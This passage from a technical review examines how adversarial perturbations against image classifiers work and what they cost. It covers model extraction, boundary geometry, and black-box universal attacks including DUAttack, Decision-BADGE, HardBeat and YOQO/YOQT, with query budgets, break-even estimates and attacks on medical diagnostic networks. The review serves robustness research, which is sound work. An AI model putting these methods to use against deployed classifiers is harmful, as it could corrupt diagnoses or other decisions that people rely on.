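A nearly exact copy is harder to judge. Ito and colleagues measured 98 percent agreement on random noise, but a universal perturbation depends on the boundary close to real images, where agreement could be higher or lower.

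### Size, precision and other architectures

The number of queries rises quickly with the size of the input, because measuring one normal takes a binary search for almost every input value. In the second layer of the 64-input network, Chen, Tang and colleagues used about 300,000 bends and roughly 6,000 queries per bend, which is what measuring two normals would take at 48 queries per search. At the same rate, one bend would take about 295,000 queries in a network with 3,072 inputs and 14 million in one for 224-by-224-pixel colour images. Carlini and colleagues found that later layers of their network can require millions of bends, so a label-only attack on it could take hundreds of billions of queries.

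Extraction attacks also need much greater precision than single-image attacks. HopSkipJump makes progress with estimates of the normal that are nearly 89 degrees off, but an extraction attack solves equations in which small errors carry over from layer to layer. Chen, Dong and colleagues located boundary points to within 10⁻¹² or less. On one network with 2,048 inputs, tightening the tolerance from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ reduced the largest error in any parameter from about 0.0007 to 0.000005.

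Such precision is impossible against a service that accepts only ordinary image files. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in a file are about 0.004 apart, four billion times the coarser of those two tolerances. Carlini and colleagues also drew the starting points for their sign tests from values between −5 and 5, most of which an image file cannot represent. Many deployed networks compute with 32 bits or fewer, and the rounding makes the bends even harder to locate.

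Knowing the architecture may matter less in future. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose design the attacker doesn't know. Other attacks target networks with activation functions other than ReLU, though Chen, Tang and colleagues list these separately from the label-only work. With a smooth activation function, the boundary can curve everywhere, so the attacker has no sharp bends to find.

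The fully connected CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked classifies only 52 percent of test images correctly, while they cite 99.5 percent for a large vision transformer. Such transformers use smooth activation functions and multiply together values computed from the input, so their boundaries aren't made of flat pieces. ResNet-50 uses ReLU units and its boundary has bends, but the network has millions of units in dozens of layers.

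## Boundary geometry: why one perturbation can change many decisions

An attacker with a universal perturbation doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each image or recover the whole network. Such a perturbation can exist only if the decision boundaries near different images have something in common. Researchers have looked for this common structure mostly with white-box access, using gradients and curvatures that an attacker limited to queries can't compute directly.

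### Adding up small steps

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations one image at a time. Their procedure starts with a perturbation *v* of zero and adds it to the first image. If the label stays the same, DeepFool finds the smallest step that takes the perturbed image to the boundary, and the procedure adds that step to *v*. If *v* exceeds the size limit, the procedure replaces it with the closest vector within the limit. It then moves to the next image. A later step can undo the effect of an earlier one, so the procedure goes through the images repeatedly until *v* changes a chosen share of the labels.

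Under the L-infinity limit of 10, fooling rates on new images across six ImageNet networks ranged from 77.8 percent on VGG-19 to 93.7 percent on VGG-F. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the decision on more than 30 percent of new images. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built perturbations against slightly altered copies of each network and reached an average of 95.9 percent on five networks under the same limit, compared with 82.5 percent for the original procedure.

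A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images, each shuffle gave a different perturbation, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. They also retrained VGG-F on images with ten such perturbations added at random. A new perturbation then had a fooling rate of 76.2 percent, and after a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0 percent.

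The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85 percent of the labels, while random vectors of the same norm changed 10 percent. A random vector would need a norm of about 20,000 to change most of the labels.

### What aligned normals make possible

Suppose 100 images each lie 1 unit from a flat boundary, and the normal to each boundary has a cosine of 0.3 with a common direction *v*. A step of *t* units along *v* brings every image 0.3*t* closer to its boundary, so all 100 labels change after 1/0.3, or about 3.3 units. The same step works on any new image that lies 1 unit from its boundary, if the boundary's normal has the same cosine with *v*.

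If the normals are instead random in 150,528 dimensions, their cosines with any fixed direction are typically about 0.0026 in magnitude. Half of the images move away from their boundaries and never cross them, and the other half typically need a step of about 390 units to reach theirs.

Even with random normals, an attacker can change the labels of all 100 images used to build the perturbation. The normals are almost perpendicular to one another, so their average has a cosine of about 0.1 with each, and a step of 10 units in that direction is enough. For a new image, however, the average is a random direction. With aligned normals, the parts that differ mostly cancel, so the average has a cosine of about 0.95 with *v*, and a step of about 3.5 units along it changes the label of a new image. Alignment would therefore explain why a few hundred images are enough to build a perturbation that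 works on many others.

In practice, the alignment can be much weaker than 0.3. The figure of 20,000 for random vectors implies that a typical ImageNet image lies only about 50 units from the boundary. A step of 2,000 units crosses a flat boundary at that distance if its cosine with the normal is at least about 0.026. That cosine is ten times the typical value for a random direction, but it puts the step only 1.5 degrees from perpendicular to the normal.

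### Measuring the normals

To check whether boundary normals align across images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision for each of many images. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so scaling it to length 1 gives the normal. They used the normals as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the normals were parallel, only one singular value would be above zero.

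For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random vectors fell slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. The researchers drew a random vector with a norm of 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular vectors. It changed the labels of nearly 38 percent of images that they hadn't used to find the subspace. This is well above the 10 percent for random vectors in the full space, but less than half the rate for the universal perturbation, so the direction within the subspace matters too.

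*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still cites the shared subspace of normals in its account of universal perturbations. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* has a similar-sounding result, but it concerns one image at a time. If a network is roughly linear near an image, the smallest perturbation that changes the classification is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. That space can differ from image to image, so the result doesn't imply that images share any directions.

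### Boundaries that bend around the image

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked how much of the effect aligned normals could explain. Suppose every image lies 1 unit from a flat boundary and all the normals lie in a subspace of *m* dimensions. They proved that some vector of length at most √(*e*·*m*)/δ then changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images, if it can be added to some images and subtracted from others. For 100 dimensions and 80 percent of images, the bound is 82 units. If each unit is 50 pixel-value units, that is about 4,100, twice the norm of the actual perturbations, even though those use the same sign for every image. The true minimum could be smaller than the bound, but the researchers concluded that flat boundaries give only a partial explanation.

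Their fuller explanation depends on curvature. A boundary is positively curved where it bends around the image, as the surface of a ball bends around a point inside it. Suppose an image lies 1 unit below the surface of a ball of radius 50, and everything outside the ball has a different label. A step perpendicular to the normal would never cross a flat boundary, but it leaves the ball after √(50² − 49²), or about 10 units. A step in the opposite direction leaves the ball after the same distance. A direction can therefore work on many images without being aligned with their normals, as long as their boundaries are all positively curved along it.

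The corresponding theorem assumes a subspace of *m* dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of directions. The curvature is measured so that κ is 0.01 for the ball in the example. There is then a single vector that changes at least a share 1 − δ − β of the labels and has a length of at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/*m*)/κ + 1/√κ.

In the example, the second term is 10, which matches the sideways distance to the surface. The first term allows for directions that point slightly away from the nearest part of the boundary. With *m* = 100 and δ = 0.2, it adds about 21 units.

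To test the assumption, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the boundary of a LeNet network near 100 training images from CIFAR-10. They averaged the second derivatives at these boundary points and kept the directions with the greatest positive curvature. The boundary near 1,000 validation images was also positively curved along most of these directions, provided that the researchers kept only a few. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed nearly 85 percent of labels, though they were only a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. The earlier procedure did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images.

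Flat boundaries would not easily produce this result. If each image had a single flat boundary nearby, a vector and its opposite could never both cross it, so random vectors from any subspace would change at most half of the labels on average. The rate can exceed half when images have several classes nearby, but the fooling rates were lower when the researchers drew random vectors from the subspace of normals instead.

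The original procedure does not use curvature, yet its perturbations also lay along directions in which the boundary curves strongly, both for LeNet and for CaffeNet on ImageNet. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions. The evidence is weaker for the ImageNet networks than for LeNet because it comes from cross-sections of the boundary near individual images.

### Directions that carry the class

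In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that networks rely on these same curved directions to classify ordinary images. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes raised the score for "frog" in much the same way on almost any image. When the researchers kept only the components of each image along the most curved directions, several networks still classified many images correctly. Moving an image along the flat directions had almost no effect on its predicted class.

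The singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern of accuracy as the curved directions, so the normals and the curvature seem to reveal largely the same structure. This could help an attacker who sees only labels, who can estimate normals but would find curvature much harder to measure because it involves billions of second derivatives.

It also means a defender can't remove these directions without losing accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. The resizing lowered its accuracy from 57.75 to 48.1 percent. DeepFool's perturbations, computed without the resizing, changed 41.65 percent of labels instead of all of them. When the perturbations were made ten times as large, they changed 88.3 percent.

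Another explanation is that the perturbation acts as an input in its own right. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to a photograph. VGG-19's 1,000 class scores for the sum correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with its scores for the photograph alone. In effect, the photograph acted as background noise. The effect was weaker for an untargeted universal perturbation, and perturbations made for a single image showed the reverse pattern.

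*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) supports this view. DenseNet-121 classifies one of the paper's perturbations, shown alone, as a safe, and classifies cropped parts of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. Lee and colleagues made their perturbations without photographs, by maximising the activity inside a network and using crops of the unfinished perturbation as training images. The average fooling rate on five networks was 89.95 percent, so an attacker with full access to a network may not need natural images.

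A pattern can dominate a network's decision without being a good guide to the class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, gave each training image a random new label from ten broad classes and added a perturbation aimed at that class, so the perturbation was the only clue to the label. A network trained with perturbations made for each image classified 74.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly. One trained with universal perturbations classified only 23.2 percent correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing, even though the universal perturbations contained recognisable shapes resembling birds or dogs' heads.

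### Repeated textures

Universal perturbations often look like repeating textures. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested whether textures made without knowledge of a network could also serve as universal perturbations. They used Perlin noise, which graphics programmers use to imitate natural surfaces, and Gabor noise, made of overlapping striped patches. Four numbers control the appearance of each.

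They drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind and added them to 5,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 16. The median error rate of Inception v3 was 57.7 percent with Perlin noise and 49.1 percent with Gabor noise. With unstructured noise of the same size it was 27.0 percent, not far above the 22.3 percent on unaltered images. These rates overstate the fooling rate because they include images the network already misclassified. The limit was also 60 percent higher than the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used.

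Co and colleagues suggest that the networks are sensitive to many small, simple features added together. The early layers of image networks often detect stripes and edges, so a repeating pattern can activate the same detectors across the image. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used a related idea to build perturbations from fairly few images, by finding the input directions that most change the values inside a network.

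A universal perturbation can apparently disrupt the features of many images without acting as a feature of any one class. For about 80 percent of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label applied to no more than 10 percent of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, by contrast, found that their perturbations moved most images into a few dominant classes.

### The size of a class's region

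Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the dominant classes occupy large regions of the input space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how widely such regions spread. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned a chosen class with more than 90 percent confidence. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they varied along more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied along about 20.

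Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this widespread comes close to every image, which would explain why small perturbations exist. In tests on 18 networks, robustness fell as the number of dimensions rose. However, the random starting noise already varied in every dimension, so the high figures may mainly reflect how close each class is to almost any noise image. Closeness also doesn't imply that a universal perturbation exists, because the shortest path into the region could differ for every image.

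*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimated how much of the decision boundary lies near the data. In convolutional networks trained on three sets of small images, less boundary near the data was associated with higher accuracy, but the pattern was less consistent in fully connected networks. The paper left curvature to future work. Neither 2026 study tested whether boundary normals near different images are aligned, so the most direct evidence for shared directions still comes from older convolutional networks.

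### What an attacker could learn from labels

If the useful directions lie in a small subspace, an attacker has far fewer directions to search. But the researchers used gradients or second derivatives to find the subspaces of normals and curved directions. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* narrows the search for query-only attacks, but it gets its subspace from a reference model and additional images. The Perlin and Gabor patterns need no gradients, though they cover only a small part of the possible perturbations.

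The example with 100 images shows roughly how many queries it takes to find a shared direction from labels alone. A batch of 100 HopSkipJump probes gives an estimate of one normal whose cosine with the true normal is only about 0.021. If the attacker averages such estimates over many images, the errors tend to cancel and the shared part remains. When each normal has a cosine of 0.3 with *v*, getting an average with a cosine of 0.5 to *v* takes about 880,000 probes, or 100 on each of 8,800 images. Moving a new image along this average would change its label after about 6.7 units, twice the distance needed along *v*.

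An attacker who already knew a subspace of 9,408 dimensions containing *v* would need only about 55,000 probes. Both totals leave out the queries needed to find a boundary point near each image. They also depend heavily on the assumed alignment. With a cosine of 0.03, close to the minimum that a flat boundary would require in the ImageNet experiments, the totals would rise a hundredfold, to about 88 million probes in the full space and 5.5 million in the subspace.

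## Experiments on universal perturbations built from queries

An attacker who wants one perturbation for many images has to query the classifier on many images. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018) tried this in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, using only the labels the classifier returned. They extended the distance *g*(θ), which Cheng and colleagues' OPT attack minimises for one image, to a set of images. For a direction θ, their function *h*(θ) is the shortest distance along θ at which the labels of all the images have changed.

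Suppose the labels of five images change at distances of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 along some direction. Then *h* is 20, the largest of these distances, and a change of direction that shortens only the other four does not reduce it. Hogan and Kailkhura found *h* hard to minimise and replaced it with two variants. ProbAttack requires only a chosen share of the labels to change, so for a share of 80 percent its value is 6. NormAttack combines all five distances in a norm (21.6 for the L2 norm), so a reduction in any one of them helps lower the value.

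The attacker improves θ with small random turns, as in OPT, but NormAttack needs a separate search for every image after each turn. With 100 images and ten queries per search, one measurement takes 1,000 queries. At two measurements per update, 1,000 updates take about 2 million queries. The paper gives no query total for its own runs.

Hogan and Kailkhura tested NormAttack on a small convolutional network with 82.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. On 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the attack reached a high fooling rate with small perturbations. They treat 90 percent as the best possible rate, because a classifier guessing at random among ten classes would still return the original label a tenth of the time. Elsewhere, however, they say that larger perturbations reach 100 percent. They do not say whether the attack had already queried the test images, so the experiment is weak evidence of universality.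 They left transfer to future work.

Later researchers overlooked this paper. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) call their label-only method the first of its kind. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) say that nobody had yet built universal perturbations with any kind of black-box access.

### Textures and stripes

The Perlin and Gabor textures that Co and colleagues tested, also in 2018, allow a label-only search that takes very few queries. An attacker can pick a few patterns at random, try each on some images, and keep the one that causes the most errors. Among 1,000 Perlin patterns, the best raised Inception v3's error rate from 22.3 to 73.2 percent, and a quarter raised it to at least 63.7 percent. Ten random patterns include at least one from that top quarter 94 percent of the time. Trying each of the ten on 50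 images takes 500 queries and measures each pattern's error rate to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell strong patterns from weak ones.

Co and colleagues also chose patterns by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings to try next. They report that this was five times as query-efficient as choosing patterns at random.

Wu and colleagues' attack, DUAttack, builds its perturbation from diagonal stripes. At each step, it picks a diagonal line of pixels in one colour channel, wrapping around at the edge of the image. It tries both adding the line to the perturbation and subtracting it, queries the classifier on all the images with each version, and keeps the version that changes more labels. A momentum term carries earlier choices forward so that successive steps don't cancel, and the attack rescales the result to a fixed L2 norm.

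Wu and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 steps. They report no query count, but querying two versions of each image at every step would take at most 1 million queries. They tested each perturbation on 10,000 other images, counting only those the network had classified correctly. With an L2 norm of about 4,000 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 77.36 percent of them, VGG-19 on 65.10 percent, ResNet-50 on 40.93 percent, GoogLeNet on 34.63 percent and ResNet-101 on 32.82 percent.

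On VGG-16, the white-box procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached a success rate of only 57.78 percent with the same number of images as DUAttack and a perturbation of similar norm. The stripes probably explain much of DUAttack's lead. In a test on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on 83.08 percent of images when it used stripes, 68.36 percent when CMA-ES chose the changes, and 44.88 percent when it altered random pixels. All three perturbations were about the same size.

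### Turning a batch of labels into a score

The label a model gives one image changes abruptly, but the share of correct labels in a batch changes in much smaller steps. *Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) bases its attack on this. The attack draws a random pattern that slightly raises or lowers every pixel value, then queries a batch of 256 images twice, once with the pattern added to the current perturbation and once with it subtracted. If the model labels 120 images correctly in the first case and 128 in the second, adding the pattern is better because it causes more errors, and the difference of 8 sets the size of the update. The attack smooths these updates with Adam, a standard method for training neural networks.

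The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity limit of 10. Yu and colleagues built the perturbations from the 50,000 training images and measured success on the separate test images. DUAttack had the same number of updates, and the random noise had the same L2 norm as the optimised perturbations.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Decision-BADGE | DUAttack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
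| ResNet-18 | 95.48% | 85.88% | 85.10% | 10.53% |
| MobileNet v2 | 92.61% | 88.06% | 82.49% | 24.11% |
| VGG-19 | 93.86% | 63.53% | 59.60% | 10.13% |
| Swin-T | 77.59% | 65.70% | 42.66% | 10.98% |
| ViT-T | 62.45% | 57.67% | 36.19% | 7.02% |

Each perturbation took about 80 million queries (156,000 updates at 512 queries each), or 1,600 for every training image. Yu and colleagues compared attacks by running time and left reducing the number of queries to future work, but their tests of batch size suggest that large savings are possible. After about 200,000 updates on ResNet-18, batches of 256 images gave a success rate of 87.71 percent with 102 million queries, while batches of 32 gave 83.39 percent with 12.8 million. With batches of a single image, the rate was 21.03 percent.

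When Yu and colleagues gave the same attack access to scores, its best success rate on ResNet-18 was 88.17 percent, compared with 87.22 percent with labels alone. Scores usually help an attacker who has one image, because small changes to that image all return the same label. In a large batch, some images are always close enough to the boundary for a small change to alter their labels, so the attacker can tell from labels alone whether the perturbation is improving.

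The attack could also target a chosen class, but its success varied. On average, 70 to 89 percent of test images were assigned to the target class, depending on the network. On ResNet-18, the figure was 91.63 percent when the target was frog but 10.02 percent when it was deer, about the share of deer in the test set.

### A patch for each pair of classes

A patch completely replaces a small area of an image. It is easy to see, so the relevant limit is its area. In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) used their HardBeat attack to build patches from labels alone. Each patch has to make a model classify images of one class, such as cats, as another chosen class, such as dogs. The patch is universal only within the original class, but it is also targeted, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error.

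HardBeat first tries random patches in random places and keeps the best location. Patches with extreme pixel values work better as starting points than those with moderate values. The attack then adds small random changes to the patch, checks which changes produce the target label on each image, and averages them much as HopSkipJump averages its probes.

A plain average works badly because the changes that help on different images are often opposite and cancel out. HardBeat therefore gives more weight to images on which the latest changes have helped, and less to those on which the patch already fools the classifier. For patches that make the classifier label cats as dogs on CIFAR-10, this weighting raised the success rate from 20.9 to 80.1 percent. The attack also sometimes returns to earlier successful patches, or blends two of them, in case it can no longer improve the current one.

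Tao and colleagues gave HardBeat 100 images of the original class and 50,000 queries for each pair of classes. Its patch measured 7 by 7 pixels, or 4.79 percent of the image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, HardBeat succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for 7 of the 90 pairs, more than half the time for 25, and 10 percent of the time or less for 30. An adapted version of HopSkipJump succeeded more than half the time for 7 pairs and more than 90 percent of the time for none. On traffic signs, with 25,000 queries per pair, HardBeat succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for 20 of 200 pairs.

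Tao and colleagues found that white-box attacks also did poorly on the hardest pairs, so lack of information is not the only cause of the failures. The success rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have taken the 100 attack images from the test set and then measured success on the whole test set. For CIFAR-10, this would mean that the attack had already queried a tenth of the relevant images.

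### One or two queries per image

With score feedback, an attacker can build a universal perturbation without sending many versions of the same image. Willmott and colleagues designed two such attacks, partly to avoid defences that detect near-duplicate queries. YOQO (You Only Query Once) queries the network once per image, and YOQT (You Only Query Twice) queries it twice. Both use the network's scores to calculate a loss that rises as the probability assigned to the correct class falls.

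YOQO uses CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that DACES applies to single images. Each candidate is a small tile that the attack repeats across the whole image. The attack adds each candidate to a different batch of images, queries every image once, and ranks the candidates by their average loss.

One image per candidate is too few for such a ranking, because the classifier is much easier to fool on some images than on others. Suppose the loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 2, while the better of two candidates raises the average loss by only 0.5. With one image each, the difference between the two measurements has a standard error of 2.8, so the ranking is little better than chance. With 128 images each, the standard error is 0.25, and the better candidate comes out ahead about 98 percent of the time. This takes 256 queries, each with a different image.

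YOQT tests two opposite changes on the same image and subtracts one loss from the other, so the image's own difficulty largely cancels. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, four images give the same standard error of 0.25, using 8 queries instead of 256. The attack averages many such differences to estimate a gradient and moves the perturbation along it.

On handwritten digits, the pairing raised the success rate after 1,000 queries from 49.9 percent with YOQO to 88.7 percent with YOQT. The L-infinity limit was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, so these perturbations were very visible.

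For ImageNet, Willmott and colleagues used a limit of 0.05. They queried 40,000 images, using 40,000 queries for YOQO and 80,000 for YOQT. They measured success on correctly classified images from a separate set of 10,000. Each figure in the table is the median of five attacks.

| Network | YOQO | YOQT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.45% | 71.45% |
| ResNet-101 | 60.95% | 64.62% |
| VGG-16 | 67.45% | 76.87% |
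| DenseNet-161 | 72.39% | 64.08% |
| Inception v3 | 21.95% | 45.77% |

YOQO's tiles measured 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, so the attack searched only 27 numbers, while YOQT searched 192. Tiles found by such small searches can fool most networks on most images, which fits the earlier evidence that repeated textures disrupt the same features everywhere. The exception was Inception v3, which Willmott and colleagues describe as one of the hardest ImageNet networks to attack, even for white-box methods.

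Targeted attacks failed with small tiles and needed far more queries than untargeted ones. On ResNet-50, YOQT used 4 million queries for each target class and succeeded on 51.92 percent of images when the target was terrapin, 51.33 percent for panpipe and 44.45 percent for ocarina. YOQO used 40 million queries and reached 20.57 percent for ocarina. The researchers concede that this many queries is impractical for a real attack.

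Two details of the targeted results are inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of 66 percent for two queries per image on ImageNet, well above all three detailed results. This figure is close to the 66.8 percent that YOQT averaged on handwritten digits, so it may have come from the wrong experiment. The 40 million queries reported for YOQO would need 40 million images at one query per image, but the paper describes a supply of about 14 million. Either YOQO reused images in some form or the query count is wrong.

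Score-based attacks can also build universal patches. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each designed to make a VGG network assign any image to one chosen class, wherever the patch is placed. The patches had an average success rate of 70.8 percent on new images across ten random target classes. The attack built them using batches of only 30 images. When Tao and colleagues limited the same method to the classifier's output labels on CIFAR-10, its success rate exceeded 50 percent for only 9 of 90 class pairs.

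### Medical images and other data

Medical images are a useful test because they look very different from ordinary photographs. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021) attacked networks that make diagnoses from images of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Their attack adapts SimBA, a score-based attack on single images. The adapted version picks a smooth wave pattern at random, tries adding and subtracting it, and keeps the change if it lowers the network's confidence in its original answers, summed over all the images.

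The attack ran for up to 5,000 steps on 1,000 skin images, 800 retinal scans or 200 X-rays. Each step tries one or two versions of every image, so the attack could use up to 10 million queries for skin lesions and 2 million for X-rays. Koga and Takemoto then measured the fooling rate on the remaining images in each collection.

For skin lesions, perturbations whose L2 norm was 4 percent of the average image's had fooling rates of 71.9 to 78.8 percent on three networks, compared with 5.3 to 13.6 percent for random noise of the same size. For retinal scans, the rates were 44.9 to 75.1 percent with an L-infinity limit of 8 percent, but the rate on ResNet-50 fell to 5.5 percent when the attack used the L2 norm. In earlier work, a white-box attack on one of the skin lesion networks reached about 90 percent, using 7,000 images instead of 1,000.

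Fooling rates for chest X-rays were between 41.8 and 51.5 percent because the perturbations pushed nearly every image towards a diagnosis of pneumonia. Half of the X-rays already had that diagnosis, so the fooling rate could hardly exceed 50 percent even when the attack worked on almost all of the healthy patients' X-rays.

Attacks were much less reliable at changing the diagnosis to healthy. With a perturbation aimed at the healthy class, VGG-16 classified 97.4 percent of X-rays as healthy, but ResNet-50 classified only 53.8 percent as healthy, compared with 57.6 percent under random noise. For retinal scans, attacks aimed at the healthy class did no better than random noise on any network, while attacks aimed at one serious disease succeeded on more than 92 percent of scans.

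*BB-Patch* (2024) reports experiments on photographs of distracted drivers. A black-box patch, built without access to the model's parameters, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.63 to 51.20 percent. A white-box universal patch reduced it only to 65.70 percent, so the gap may reflect a weak white-box method as much as a strong black-box one.

Evidence from audio is less direct. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) generated universal perturbations with full access to one speaker-recognition model, then applied them to another. The experiment therefore tests whether the perturbations transfer, not whether queries can find them.

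### When a universal perturbation pays off

Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries hardly matters for a universal attack, because the attacker pays for the perturbation once and can use it on any number of images. That is true only for an attacker with enough images to attack. Suppose a universal perturbation takes *Q* queries to build and works on a share *r* of new images, while a single-image attack needs *c* queries for each success. The universal perturbation saves *r*·*c* queries per image, so it pays off after

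*Q* / (*r*·*c*) images.

Co and colleagues cite a score-based attack that averaged 1,000 queries per ImageNet image, which gives a rough value for *c*. At that rate, YOQO's 40,000 queries would be enough to attack 40 images. But YOQO fools ResNet-50 on only 67.45 percent of images, so it must be applied to about 59 images to fool 40. On Inception v3, where its success rate is 21.95 percent, it must be applied to about 182.

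An attacker who wants to fool the network on every image can try the universal perturbation first, then attack the images it fails on one at a time. The formula stays the same if those images are no harder to attack than average. But they probably lie farther from the boundary and take more queries, which reduces the number of queries saved and delays the break-even point.

The break-even point also comes later when the single-image attack is better. ADBA needs only labels and averaged 686 queries on ResNet-50 under the same L-infinity limit. Compared with ADBA, YOQO breaks even after 86 images and YOQT after 163. With the average of 249 queries from the DPAttack experiments, YOQO needs 238 images. The comparison still favours the universal attacks, because they could use scores.

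The label-only universal attacks must be used on many more images before they save queries, as the table shows. The SimBA figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran SimBA on the CIFAR-10 test images under the same L-infinity limit as Decision-BADGE. SimBA made 19.1 million updates, or about 1,900 per image if the count covers all 10,000, and each update takes one or two queries. It succeeded on 78.25 percent of the images.

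| Universal attack | Target | Queries to build | Success on new images | Single-image attack | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOQO | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40,000 | 67.45% | ADBA | 86 |
| YOQT | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80,000 | 71.45% | ADBA | 163 |
| DUAttack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | up to 1 million | 40.93% | Khine and colleagues' attack, 1,000 queries | up to 2,400 |
| Decision-BADGE, batches of 32 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.8 million | 83.39% | SimBA | 3,100 to 6,300 |
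| Decision-BADGE, batches of 256 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80 million | 85.88% | SimBA | 19,000 to 38,000 |

Even this comparison is too favorable to DUAttack's universal perturbation, which has a norm of about 4,000, or 15.7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Khine and colleagues' attack reached an average norm of 7.3, less than half as large, on a ResNet-50 in 1,000 queries. If the attacker needs perturbations that small, the universal one may not work at all, in which case it would not save queries no matter how many images the attacker has.

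DUAttack can need far fewer queries if it uses fewer images. With 32 images, and therefore at most 64,000 queries, it still fooled VGG-16 on more than half of 10,000 new images. If attacking images one at a time takes 1,000 queries per success, DUAttack needs fewer queries for the same number of successes once its perturbation has been applied to 130 images.

An attacker needs a separate patch for each pair of source and target classes. Getting images from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes misclassified as one target class therefore takes nine patches, or 450,000 queries at HardBeat's budget of 50,000 per patch, and many of the patches will probably fail.

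### Older networks, larger perturbations and familiar images

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2018, and some used very small ones. Yu and colleagues also attacked two transformers, but ViT-T classified only 62.45 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any attack, compared with 95.48 percent for ResNet-18, so those results are weak evidence about well-trained transformers. Zheng and colleagues found that a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, resisted single-image query attacks better than older networks.

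More recent work on query efficiency has not targeted universal attacks. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, and DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), both build a new perturbation for each image. DPAttack uses the frequencies in each image to find a better starting point, so it would need changes before it could produce one perturbation for a whole set of images.

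Success also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation allowed. DUAttack's norm of about 4,000 is twice the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set for white-box universal perturbations. Perturbations that Wu and colleagues built on VGG-16 and applied to ResNet-50 succeeded 43.14 percent of the time at a norm of 3,912, but 7.99 percent at 1,123. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-19, Decision-BADGE's success rate fell from 68.94 to 38.63 percent when Yu and colleagues reduced the L-infinity limit from 10 to 7. On handwritten digits, its rate was 0.44 percent at a limit of 10 and 87.51 percent at a limit of 99.

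These sharp drops matter because a single-image attack can keep shrinking its perturbation as long as the attacker has queries left, but a universal perturbation has to push many images across a decision boundary at once, including images far from any boundary.

The attackers in these experiments also had unusually suitable images. Yu and colleagues used the target's training set with its correct labels, as Willmott and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, YOQO used 40,000 labelled images from the same collection as the test images. It needs the correct labels for its untargeted attacks because getting the original label from the network would take a second query. Koga and Takemoto deliberately avoided the training data but still drew their attack and test images from the same medical collections.

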